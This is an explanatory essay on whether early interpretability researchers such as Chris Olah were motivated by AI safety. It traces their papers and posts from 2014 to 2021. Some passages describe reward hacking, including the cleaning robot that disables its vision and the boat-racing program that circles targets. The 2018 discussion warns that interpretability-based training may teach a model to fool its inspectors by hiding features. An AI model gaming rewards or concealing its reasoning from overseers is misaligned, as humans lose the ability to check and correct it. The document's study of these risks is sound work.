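# Were early neural network interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety?

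## Who were the early interpretability researchers, and what would count as evidence of their motives?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. One branch, circuits-style interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer networks from their individual neurons and the connections between them. Chris Olah and a small group of collaborators developed this branch between about 2014 and 2020, first at Google Brain, a deep-learning research group, and then at the AI company OpenAI. It is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that AI safety motivates many of the field's studies.

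It is less clear whether safety also motivated the people who began the work. Olah co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016. He and his collaborators also presented their research as a kind of natural science, and he has often said that he simply wanted to know what goes on inside neural networks.

### Neural networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the colour values of the pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label. A neuron in between multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Activity in a lower neuron therefore excites the higher one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the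 weight is negative. A training program sets the weights by running many examples through the network and, after each step, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Neural networks are opaque because people write only the training procedure, which produces a very long list of numbers that does the job without anyone knowing how. With ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible for what the program does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a favourite saying of Olah's, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei worked with Olah at OpenAI and later founded the AI company Anthropic with him and others.

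Researchers had long looked at the weights in the first layer, because those attach directly to red, green and blue and are easy to read. A weight deeper in the network connects one neuron to another, and it means nothing until someone knows what the two neurons respond to. Olah explained the problem this way in a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good.)

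Feature visualization is one way to distinguish what causes a neuron to respond from what merely correlates with its response. The researcher starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats this until the neuron responds strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity. Researchers usually check the result against real photographs that activate the same neuron.

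A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a small part of a network, made of features and the weights connecting them, that performs an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose task includes distinguishing about a hundred kinds of dog. Across three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing ones. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Further neurons then take excitation from both pathways, so they respond to dog heads facing either way.

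The result surprised the researchers, because the network could have relied on eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The claim is also falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Other parts of the network were harder to interpret. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and such neurons remained a serious obstacle.

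The technical work alone does not show why anyone did it. The dog-head circuit, for example, could equally interest someone who wonders how vision works or someone who hopes one day to check a powerful AI system for hidden faults.

### The founders and a timeline

*Zoom In* has six authors, all at OpenAI when it appeared: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. According to its contribution notes, in 2018 Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights. Goh extended this and found the first recurring pattern. Cammarata then took on much larger circuits, Schubert studied a family of neurons that respond to changes in fine texture, and Petrov and Carter helped build the tools. An earlier collaborator, Alex Mordvintsev, had worked with Olah at Google.

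Barez and colleagues trace attempts to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s and earlier, so none of these researchers was the first. Amodei says Olah's ambition to understand everything a network does set him apart.

Most of the dates below come from the second part of the 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. The years at Google Brain come from an online encyclopedia entry, IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*.

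| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Olah, who has left university, wins a Thiel Fellowship ($100,000 for people under 20 to pursue their own projects) and works on 3D printing |
| About 2013 | He switches to machine learning after joining a seminar that Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, runs in Toronto |
| 2014 | He joins Google Brain as an intern and stays one for two years |
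| 2015 | Mordvintsev, Olah and a colleague publish DeepDream, dreamlike pictures made by adjusting an image until it strongly activates a network's neurons |
| 2016 | Olah co-writes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2017 | "Feature Visualization" appears in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that Olah co-founded |
| 2018 | Olah moves to OpenAI, founds its interpretability group, the Clarity team, and starts on the work that leads to circuits |
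| March 2020 | *Zoom In* opens a series of articles on circuits |
| December 2020 | Olah leaves OpenAI |
| 2021 | Olah, Amodei and other former colleagues launch Anthropic |

Olah has left a far larger public record than his collaborators, so much of what one can say about "the founders" is really about him.

### Three readings of the history

The safety-first reading is that concern about AI was among the reasons for the work from the beginning. Two named sources come close to asserting this. TIME's *Chris Olah* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as a field designed to look inside algorithms "in order to make them safer", but this is a 2024 description of the field's purpose. Wiblin went further in the first part of the 80,000 Hours interview in 2021, suggesting to Olah that he had spent the previous eight years, his whole career in machine learning, helping to solve the AI alignment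 problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). But Wiblin was talking about what the work had contributed, and a person can help solve a problem without having set out to.

If the safety-first reading is right, Olah should have mentioned safety in writing or conversation between about 2013 and 2015, at least privately or informally. Worry about AI should also explain some of his choices better than fascination alone. One clear statement from those years would be strong evidence for this reading.

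According to the later-safety reading, the work began as curiosity-driven science and took on a safety purpose as ties to effective altruism grew. No named author seems to have argued this about the founders in print, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) come closest in *Mechanistic?*. They write that Olah coined the field's name for a technical reason, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the pixels most important to a network's answer. Newcomers from outside the discipline arrived later, they say, many of them because they believed that language models threatened human existence. But this describes the community that formed after 2020, and it would still be true if Olah had worried about AI from the start and the newcomers later came to share his concern.

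If safety became a motive only later, through contact with effective altruists, the early documents should contain other reasons for the work, and safety should appear only after a contact that can be dated. Ideally, a change in what the founders worked on would follow. If Olah already knew effective altruists before he took up neural networks, acquaintance alone cannot explain a change of motive years later, and the explanation would have to be a later and stronger tie.

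On the mixed reading, both curiosity and safety motivated researchers from early on. Olah described himself in roughly these terms in the second part of the interview, though he was talking about his attitude in 2021. If this reading is right, both kinds of reason should appear in the early documents, in a balance that depends on the intended reader.

Almost any set of documents would fit the mixed reading, in which both curiosity and safety motivated the researchers. It can be tested only if the two motives sometimes favored different choices. The choice of which network to study might be one example. Someone who enjoys finding elegant structure can spend years on a single image classifier, while someone worried about very capable AI has a reason to move to the most capable systems available. The founders worked mainly on image models until 2020, and Amodei reports that he and Olah turned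 to language models when they started Anthropic.

Even this test is imprecise, because most machine learning research at the time was on image models. A researcher concerned with safety in 2017 might well have chosen an image classifier too. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count of papers at one of the main machine learning conferences in 2020, in which over three times as many papers referred to the leading computer-vision conference as to any conference on computational linguistics.

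### Which start, and which kind of safety?

"From the start" could refer to the start of Olah's interest in neural networks (about 2013), of DeepDream (2015), of feature visualization as a published method (2017), or of circuits (2018 for the research, 2020 for the first article). The answer may depend on which is meant. The 2016 safety paper, for example, came after DeepDream but before feature visualization and circuits. It could support the claim that circuits had a safety motive from the outset without showing why Olah took up neural networks at around the age of 19. Each collaborator also has a separate starting point. Cammarata, for instance, took up the work on weights only after Goh had extended it.

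Writers also disagree on a starting date. Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability from 2014, while Saphra and Wiegreffe begin with the first public use of the term in 2020. Two people could therefore accept the same facts and still disagree about whether safety was a motive from the start.

"AI safety" is also ambiguous. Broadly, it means preventing unintended harm from AI systems, including everyday accidents and unreliable behaviour. More narrowly, it means preventing disasters from very capable systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Olah touched on both in the 80,000 Hours interview. He worried about using systems in high-stakes settings when nobody can say how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. He said this might sound like a narrow technical matter of robustness, and that he was more concerned about a model trying to accomplish a different goal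 from the one people want.

Someone can be concerned about safety in the broad sense without being concerned about catastrophe. An engineer who wants to know whether a medical classifier relies on a quirk of the scanner is working on safety in the broad sense, but may think talk of AI catastrophe is silly. So a remark about reliability or bias in an early article is evidence only of the broad concern. Evidence about concern with catastrophe has to mention very capable future systems or the kind of failure people fear from them.

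### How far the evidence can go

The surviving record from the early years is mostly framing, meaning the reasons people gave to a particular audience. Those reasons can differ from their motives, which are the reasons they did the work.

The dog-head circuit is a good example. On 1 November 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* how Olah thought interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence safe, for instance by letting developers inspect a system for dangerous flaws before releasing it. A footnote gives the left-facing and right-facing dog detectors as an example of a circuit. Four months later the same detectors appeared in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues compare their work to the discovery of cells under the microscope and make no argument about safety.

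Olah was almost certainly interested in the risks of advanced AI by early 2020, when he was lead author on *Zoom In*, though someone who read only that paper might conclude otherwise. Hubinger warns that his 2019 post on Olah's views is an interpretation and may not match what Olah believes, but it came out of long exchanges between the two, and Olah thanked him for it in the comments. Silence about safety in a paper for machine-learning researchers is therefore only weak evidence that the author wasn't thinking about safety. The evidence is stronger if the author is also silent about it in blog posts, talks and conversations. The 2019 post isn't evidence of Olah's motives in 2014.

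Authors may also cite safety because of their audience, even when it played little part in the work. Someone who writes for effective altruists, or who hopes for a grant from a funder of safety research, has an incentive to mention safety. A statement of motive therefore deserves more weight when it differs from what the audience came to hear. Olah told listeners of 80,000 Hours, many of whom care a good deal about AI risk, that "honestly" he also just wanted to understand this crazy fact about the world. This is better evidence of curiosity than the same remark would be in a popular-science magazine. Similarly, a worry about future AI would be stronger evidence of a safety motive in an early technical article than on a safety forum.

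Career choices are often ambiguous evidence of motive, even if they look more solid than words because they require more commitment. OpenAI has described the safe development of advanced AI as part of its mission, so Olah's move there in 2018 may look like a decision about safety. But the reasons he gave 80,000 Hours fit all three readings: he wanted to build a group around his own idea of interpretability research and to share results while the work was still in progress, and he and his managers agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it. Chance also plays a part. Olah switched to machine learning partly because Nielsen's seminar was in his city and partly because his main collaborator on 3D printing had dropped out.

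Employers also make researchers' motives harder to judge. A company has views about what its researchers should publish and how they should present it, and a founder has a reason to tell the company's history in a flattering way. Amodei, who argues for interpretability on safety grounds and recruits for Anthropic in the same essay, concedes that personal experience influences his account.

Affiliations seldom show more than that people were in contact. *Zoom In* thanks Hubinger in its acknowledgements, but it also thanks the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen and dozens of others. From that list alone, one could argue that its authors were safety researchers or that they were amateur neuroscientists. The same caution applies to friendships, funding and shared authorship. Such ties become informative when they come before a change in what someone worked on and that person has said the two are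 connected.

A person's recollection is the only direct testimony about why they did something, and it can be wrong even on simple matters. In the 2021 interview, Wiblin introduced Olah as having spent four years at Google Brain, matching IQ.wiki's dates of 2014 to 2018. Later, Wiblin asked about "six years or something like that", and Olah replied that it was five-something years, maybe six. The mistake is harmless, but it concerned a simple fact from only a few years earlier, and the wording of the question may have contributed to it.

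People probably misremember what they cared about at twenty more easily than where they worked. By 2021 Olah had helped start a company focused on safety, so he might sincerely remember his early interest in the subject as stronger than it was. He might also remember it correctly. A single document from the time that agrees with his memory would be better evidence than several later retellings.

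## What reasons did their papers and blog posts give at the time?

The earliest text that could establish what Olah cared about is an April 2014 post on his personal blog. Over the next seven years, he and his collaborators wrote a series of articles and announcements about what happens inside neural networks, nearly all of which include a sentence or two on why the work was worth doing.

A fixed rule makes the texts easier to compare. A reason counts if the authors present it as a purpose or benefit of the work anywhere in the text, including the footnotes. Thanking a safety researcher does not count. Nor does a finding that happens to bear on safety, unless the authors make the connection themselves. The categories are:

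- **Understanding:** wanting to know how networks work, out of curiosity or as a scientific aim.
- **Better models:** improving the accuracy, design or training of networks.
- **Debugging:** finding out where a particular network has gone wrong.
- **Tools for people:** using what networks have learned to help people think, design or make art.
- **Fairness:** detecting or correcting bias and discrimination.
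- **Safety (broad sense):** preventing harm or unreliable behaviour once a system is in use.
- **Catastrophic risk:** the narrower concern with very capable systems and with failures such as deceiving their overseers.

### The blog posts of 2014 and 2015

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), Olah studied networks small enough to draw, with only a few neurons in each layer. He showed that one common type of layer stretches and bends the space of inputs but cannot tear or fold it, as long as the layer's weights do not flatten that space.

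This let him prove a limit on what small networks can do. Suppose one class of points forms a disc and another forms a ring around it. A network with only two neurons per layer can never separate the two with a straight line, however many layers it has, though a third neuron makes the problem trivial. If the layers only bend the plane, the ring still surrounds the disc. If a layer flattens the plane, points from the disc and the ring land on top of each other.

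Olah opened the post with the concern that it is hard to know what a network is doing and, when it fails, what went wrong. Later he turned to improving networks. He had become "disenchanted" with standard layers and tried classifying images by their nearest neighbours instead. On handwritten digits this cut an error rate of 1% by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Networks he trained specifically for this method had error rates of 4% or 5%, but he wrote that he still liked the approach aesthetically.

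Olah came closest to alarm in a footnote, where he called it "quite troubling" that slightly altered images cause good classifiers to make mistakes. He did not explain why, and he was discussing networks that pull tangled data apart crudely and never properly untangle it, so the remark does not count as a safety reason. He thanked six people for comments, including Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who both wrote the 2016 safety paper with him. He also thanked Nielsen and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

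His January 2015 post, *Visualizing Representations*, has a much wider scope. A layer of a hundred neurons turns each input into a list of a hundred numbers. Olah used dimensionality reduction to place these lists on a flat map, keeping similar inputs close together. He mapped English words, Wikipedia articles, and sentences as represented inside a network that translated English into French. He was surprised that the translation network grouped sentences mostly by their first word. He also found a way to map many networks together according to how each arranged the same data. A researcher could use such a map to watch a network during training and notice, for example, that its learning rate was too high.

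Olah wrote that his real goal was to understand machine learning, specifically the internal operations of deep neural networks. But he spent much of the post discussing how networks, like microscopes and telescopes, could make incomprehensible data visible to people. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there might be thoughts human brains cannot think. Olah, following the interface designer Bret Victor, hoped to build tools that would let people think them. He warned that without good interfaces, people might "surrender entire modalities" to computers, and artificial intelligence would be a black box instead of extending the human mind.

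Of the early texts, this one gives the best evidence of Olah's concerns, because he was writing at length, in his own voice, about where AI should go, and had no journal reviewers to satisfy. He feared that people would be shut out of understanding. He did not mention accidents, misuse or systems with the wrong goals.

In one set of word representations, Olah found that the most "masculine" words had to do with the military, leadership and sport, and the most "feminine" ones with birth, romance and nursing. He treated these gender stereotypes as a reflection of the culture that produced the text rather than a fault in the technology, and hoped the method would be useful in sociology and in the study of gender, race and disability.

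Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the technique behind DeepDream in *Inceptionism*, a post Google published that June. They started by admitting how little anyone understood about why some models work and others don't. On the practical side, they wanted to check whether a network had learned the right features. Their images of dumbbells, for example, included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. They wrote that visualization could help correct such "training mishaps" and improve network design. They also wondered whether it could become a tool for artists and help explain the creative process.

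### Feature visualization in 2017

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried to turn these pictures into a dependable research method. Adjusting an image only to make a neuron fire usually produces unrecognizable high-frequency noise. They compared ways of preventing this, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive. They also made several images for the same neuron, because a single image may show only one of the things the neuron responds to.

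They justified this work briefly, writing that "there is a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans" without saying who had this sense or why. They ended by hoping that feature visualization, combined with other tools, would help people understand these systems. Google Research's announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), appeared the same day and offered even less justification. It opened with a question about whether readers had ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks, and closed with the hope that other researchers would use the techniques.

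Neither text mentions safety, although Olah had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the year before. The omission is hard to attribute to his co-authors, because according to the contribution notes he drafted most of the article himself.

### The 2018 passage on human feedback

Four months later, in March 2018, Olah wrote about safety in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article with Arvind Satyanarayan and five other colleagues. The article combined feature visualization with attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a network contributed to its decision. A reader could see a picture of what a neuron detects, such as a floppy ear, and how much that neuron raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

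The opening sentence gives three reasons to explain a network's decisions: building confidence about how it will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and scientific curiosity. A more unusual argument appears near the end, among suggestions for future work.

It begins with the difficulty of describing what people want. Most models at the time were trained on simple objectives that a programmer could write down, but many worthwhile tasks are too subtle for that. It gives creating interesting art as an extreme example and says milder cases arise almost whenever humans are involved. One promising answer was learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's behaviour and training pushes the model towards what they approve of.

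This works only for faults that the human judges can notice. Discrimination might be spread so thinly through a model's behaviour that no single answer looks wrong. Or a model's way of making decisions might have bad consequences only in situations that never come up in training. The article therefore proposed that people also use interpretability tools to give feedback on how the model reached its decisions, so that it might learn to make the right decisions "for the right reasons". A footnote explains that this is feasible because the tools are differentiable, so a training program can trace a judgement about what they show back to the weights that produced it.

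The paper immediately warned that this kind of training rewards a model for looking good in the interface, which "may lead to the model fooling us". For example, judges might mark down a hiring model whenever the display shows it relying on an applicant's sex. Training might remove the reliance, or it might spread the same information over neurons whose pictures look harmless, and the judges would approve either way. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the training process favours anything that passes inspection. A footnote mentions that people had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent.

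The warning also affects the rest of the article. In a section on whether readers should trust the interfaces, the authors wrote that trust is essential because the stakes can be high, "as in safety and fairness", and because training on interpretability feedback puts the tools in an adversarial setting. At the end, they hoped that interpretability would enable meaningful human oversight and help build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems".

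This is clearly a safety reason in the broad sense, but it is a borderline case of concern about catastrophe. The authors do not mention very capable future systems or a disaster, and their concrete examples are bias, discrimination and unspecified "problematic consequences". But they do use the word "aligned", and a model that learns to satisfy its inspectors while remaining faulty is the kind of failure that people worried about advanced AI have in mind.

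The passage may have come from conversations about "the relationship of interpretability to safety", for which six people are thanked in the acknowledgements: Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Amodei and Paul Christiano. Christiano, Brown and Amodei also co-wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that appears in the reference list. So by early 2018 some of the founders were discussing interpretability with safety researchers and publishing the results. Satyanarayan and Olah wrote the text, with significant input from Ian Johnson and Carter, so it is poor evidence of what Mordvintsev or Schubert thought.

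The authors thanked Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for the supportive environment at Google Brain, and Olah signed Google's announcement as one of its research scientists. OpenAI's publicity therefore cannot explain the safety language.

That announcement, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), doesn't mention safety, although Olah and Satyanarayan had just written about oversight and deception. They told Google's readers that they were pursuing one of the most exciting questions in deep learning, how neural networks do what they do. They compared their method to an MRI scan and looked forward to "deeper human understanding of neural networks". Both texts appeared on 6 March 2018, so the difference between them cannot reflect a change of mind.

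### One result, three presentations

Exactly a year later, Google and OpenAI researchers published three accounts of a joint project on activation atlases, which are maps of the combinations of neurons that a network uses. The researchers ran a million images through InceptionV1, recorded how the neurons in a layer responded at one random position in each image, and arranged the responses so that similar ones were close together. They then divided the map into a grid and drew a feature visualization for the average response in each square. The result looks like a collage, with fur shading into animal legs, then sand, then water.

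The atlas also exposed some of the network's mistakes. InceptionV1 distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles, so pasting noodles into the corner of a picture of a frying pan could make the network classify it as a wok. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the patches produced the intended classification about 40% of the time.

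In the journal article, Carter and his co-authors were interested in the patches because people had designed them using their understanding of the network. They acknowledged that automatically generated patches work far better. They wrote that such understanding could build confidence in models and reveal where a model "isn't doing what we want". They also hoped to give researchers richer feedback than trial and error, and imagined an artist dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it. When they noticed that people in the atlas had uniform skin colour, they suspected the training data, but they didn't pursue the matter or mention fairness.

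Google's similar announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), described a way to show what image classifiers "see". Its example of the network's shortcuts was a baseball whose red stitching the network confused with the open mouth of a great white shark. Carter hoped the atlases would make machine learning more accessible and interpretable.

In OpenAI's version, *Introducing Activation Atlases*, Olah and Schubert wrote that understanding neural networks "isn't solely a question of scientific curiosity", because people who cannot see inside a network cannot properly audit it or, in high-stakes settings, make sure it is safe. Engineers could review the paths through a critical piece of ordinary software, or even prove mathematically that it behaved correctly, but they were far less able to do this for neural networks. Olah and Schubert reported that noodles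 fooled the network 45% of the time. They compared the mistake to "fairness and bias issues", since in both cases a model relies on something correlated with the right answer that doesn't cause it. They described the collaboration as "safety-relevant research".

The noodle patch and the dumbbell with an arm attached both showed that a network had learned to associate an object with something that often appears beside it. In 2015 Olah and his co-authors at Google described this as a training mishap. In 2019 he and Schubert connected the same sort of discovery with auditing, fairness and safety.

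Either the author or the employer could explain why only one of the 2019 texts mentions safety. Carter wrote most of the journal article and all of Google's announcement, and perhaps safety mattered less to him than to Olah. Or perhaps OpenAI encouraged mentions of safety, which is part of its mission. Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave feedback on OpenAI's post, which ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The texts differ in both lead writer and employer, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

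The 2018 pair is more useful on this point because Olah co-wrote both texts. In 2018 the company announcement contains less about safety than the journal article, but in 2019 OpenAI's announcement contains more. Company announcements evidently do not exaggerate concern for safety as a rule. It depends on the company, and two cases are too few to say much more.

Olah also gave his reasons in a telephone interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*. He first cited scientific interest in how the models work. He then said that, to the extent that people were worried about how these systems might be used in the real world, being able to audit them might be really important. He also mentioned bias. His reasons included both curiosity and safety in the broad sense, but he didn't mention catastrophe.

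### The circuits papers and multimodal neurons

Olah's first major publication on circuits was *Zoom In*, in March 2020. He and his colleagues justified it almost entirely as science, even though by then he had been at OpenAI for about two years and had talked at length with Hubinger about making advanced AI safe.

The article claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The authors modelled these claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought a bold claim was worth stating even if it might be false. They also discussed whether artificial networks could help neuroscientists, for example by predicting a feature that someone might then find in a brain.

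"Zoom In" treats practical usefulness mainly as something to be wary of. It criticizes researchers' tendency to judge an interpretability method by whether it was useful rather than by whether it produced true statements about a network, and it favors the standards of natural science. It comes closest to stating a social purpose where it says that, if networks turned out to have little in common, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of "particular societal importance".

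The paper's intended readers help explain its emphasis. Olah and his co-authors wrote that interpretability researchers worried about not being taken seriously and about critics who called their work too qualitative or unscientific. They answered with the example of the microscope, which took decades to become a respected instrument. An appeal to the dangers of AI would not have persuaded those critics. Olah had also previously presented the ideas mostly at scientific venues, including a workshop on visualization, two Canadian AI institutes and a centre for theoretical neuroscience.

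Olah gave much the same account at a computer-vision conference that year, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He reported in his slides that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He challenged researchers to understand one network completely, since nobody had done so for any non-trivial network, and he thought that success would profoundly change the conversation about neural networks. "Neural networks are full of beautiful structure", he wrote, for anyone who takes the time to look. His open questions included how to extend the method to very large models. He did not connect that question with safety, though someone concerned with advanced AI would care about it.

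Hubinger recommended the article by Olah and colleagues to readers concerned with AI alignment, linking it to Olah's belief that machine learning should resemble the natural sciences and seek understanding first. This makes it hard to treat the scientific framing as an alternative to a safety motive, because Olah may have believed that patient science was the best route to safe systems. In that case, a purely scientific paper would have served both aims.

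The last major article in this period came out in March 2021, after Olah had left OpenAI. It was about CLIP, an OpenAI system that connects images with text. Goh led the research, according to Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021). He and his colleagues found neurons that respond to one concept in several forms. For example, a neuron that fires for a photograph of a spider may also fire for a drawing of one or for the written word "spider".

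The journal article *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* begins by comparing CLIP's multimodal neurons to neurons in the human brain, the most famous of which responded to the actress Halle Berry. OpenAI's 2021 announcement, which has the same title, opens by saying that the neurons might explain CLIP's accuracy. It adds that the discovery was an important step towards understanding the "associations and biases" such models learn. The researchers also found that text placed in an image could control many of the neurons, which gave attackers a simple way to fool the system. The difference in emphasis is similar to the one in 2019, with the article starting from science and the announcement starting partly from a social concern.

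### The stated reasons compared

The table shows how the classification rule applies to each text. Where an article and an announcement share a title, the second column shows which is which. The 2021 entry covers only the opening of OpenAI's announcement.

| Text | Type and date | Understanding | Better models | Debugging | Tools for people | Fairness | Safety (broad) | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
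| *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* | Personal blog, April 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| *Visualizing Representations* | Personal blog, January 2015 | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Mordvintsev and colleagues | Google blog, June 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| *Feature Visualization* | Journal, November 2017 | Yes | | | | | | |
| Google Research | Google blog, November 2017 | Yes | | | | | | |
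| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Journal, March 2018 | Yes | | | | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Olah and Satyanarayan | Google blog, March 2018 | Yes | | | | | | |
| *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* | Journal, March 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Carter | Google blog, March 2019 | Yes | | Yes | | | | |
| OpenAI | OpenAI blog, March 2019 | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
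| Olah and colleagues | Journal, March 2020 | Yes | | | | | | |
| Olah | Conference slides, 2020 | Yes | | | | | | |
| *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | OpenAI blog, March 2021 | Yes | | | | Yes | | |

Understanding is the only reason that appears in every row. Two of the twelve texts from 2014 to 2020 give safety as a reason, and both came after the 2016 paper. But safety did not become steadily more prominent, since the two texts from 2020 contain less about it than the 2018 journal article.

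Some entries are debatable. Carter and his co-authors hoped to build confidence in models, which could count as safety in the broad sense, though they did not connect this with the models' use in the world. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is marked as borderline for catastrophic risk, and a stricter reader might not count it at all. Changing either entry would not affect the result for 2014 and 2015, when no stated reason came close to either kind of safety.

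### What does silence about safety show?

The lack of any mention of safety in the early texts is weak evidence about Olah's motives, because he usually left it out even after the 2016 paper, when he had publicly put his name to safety research. He wrote or co-wrote eight of the texts in the table after that paper, counting Google's unsigned 2017 announcement, and six of them do not mention safety.

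For a rough calculation based on that rate, suppose an author who cares about safety leaves it out of three texts in four, while an author who doesn't care always leaves it out. Each text that doesn't mention safety then multiplies the odds that the author cares by 0.75. Three such texts, like those of 2014 and 2015, multiply the odds by about 0.42. Someone who began by thinking a safety motive as likely as not would now put it at about 30%, which makes the motive considerably less likely but doesn't rule it out.

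The true figure could be higher or lower, because eight texts are a small sample and the three early ones, which don't mention safety, are not fully independent. Before 2016, young researchers may also have had more reason to avoid a subject that many colleagues considered eccentric, which would make its absence even less informative. However, two of the three early texts appeared on Olah's own blog, where he could write what he liked. The January 2015 post is the most informative, because in it he discussed the future of AI but worried about something other than safety.

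A mention of safety can also mislead, because authors may include it out of convention. By 2019, bias and opacity were common public complaints about AI. VentureBeat began its story on activation atlases with a Google-tested model that failed to recognise Asian brides and an Amazon product that researchers accused of racial and gender bias. A company announcing a method for looking inside networks had good reason to mention fairness and auditing, even if those concerns had not motivated its researchers. The 2018 article's closing phrase about "fair, safe, and aligned" systems could be conventional too.

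The human-feedback passage is much harder to dismiss as an attempt to please readers. In it, Satyanarayan and Olah explain how their own method could be used for deception and direct readers to an obscure term for the problem. People who mention safety only to please readers don't usually do that, so the two had clearly thought about the problem.

Their passage still cannot explain how the research began. According to the contribution notes, the research grew out of interface demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015 and Olah extended in early 2017. In 2015 the two were writing about dumbbells, training mishaps and artists.

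## What does the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" show?

Between DeepDream and his main article on feature visualization, Olah helped to lead *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes ways machine learning systems might cause unintended harm and suggests research to prevent it. The paper came out in June, almost four years before *Zoom In*, so it is the most obvious evidence for the safety-first reading.

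People could use it to support three different claims:

- Olah cared about AI safety by 2016.
- Olah saw interpretability as a contribution to safety by 2016.
- Olah took up interpretability because of safety.

The paper is good evidence that Olah cared about safety, weak evidence about how he saw interpretability, and almost no evidence about why he took it up. He could have cared about safety without seeing interpretability as safety work or taking it up for that reason.

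### Five kinds of accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by an AI system's poor design. It uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the design went wrong.

The designer may have given the robot the wrong goal. In machine learning, a goal is usually a formula that scores the system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is called a reward. If the robot earns its reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the formula does not include vases. The paper calls this a negative side effect. If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, which is an example of reward hacking.

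The following year, Amodei described a real case of reward hacking in a podcast interview, Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. A program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it could score more by circling a small lagoon full of targets than by finishing the race.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term "scalable oversight" for a problem that sometimes arises when the designer knows what the robot should do but cannot check its work often enough. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people wouldn't want it to ask about every object it finds.

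The last two problems arise while the robot is learning, even if its goal is right. It may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Or it may learn to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then use them in an office (robustness to distributional shift, a change in conditions between training and use).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" examines possible remedies in some detail. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalize the robot for any difference between the office now and the office at the start. But the robot would try to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty would compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That also fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it.

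This level of detail matters when judging Olah's commitment. Leading a technical paper with 170 references takes much more work than signing an open letter, as about 8,600 people did in 2015 to call for robust and beneficial AI research.

### Everyday examples and long-term worries

The cleaning robot example suggests a concern with safety in the broad sense. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, and that discussing accidents didn't require these scenarios, which could make the discussion too speculative.

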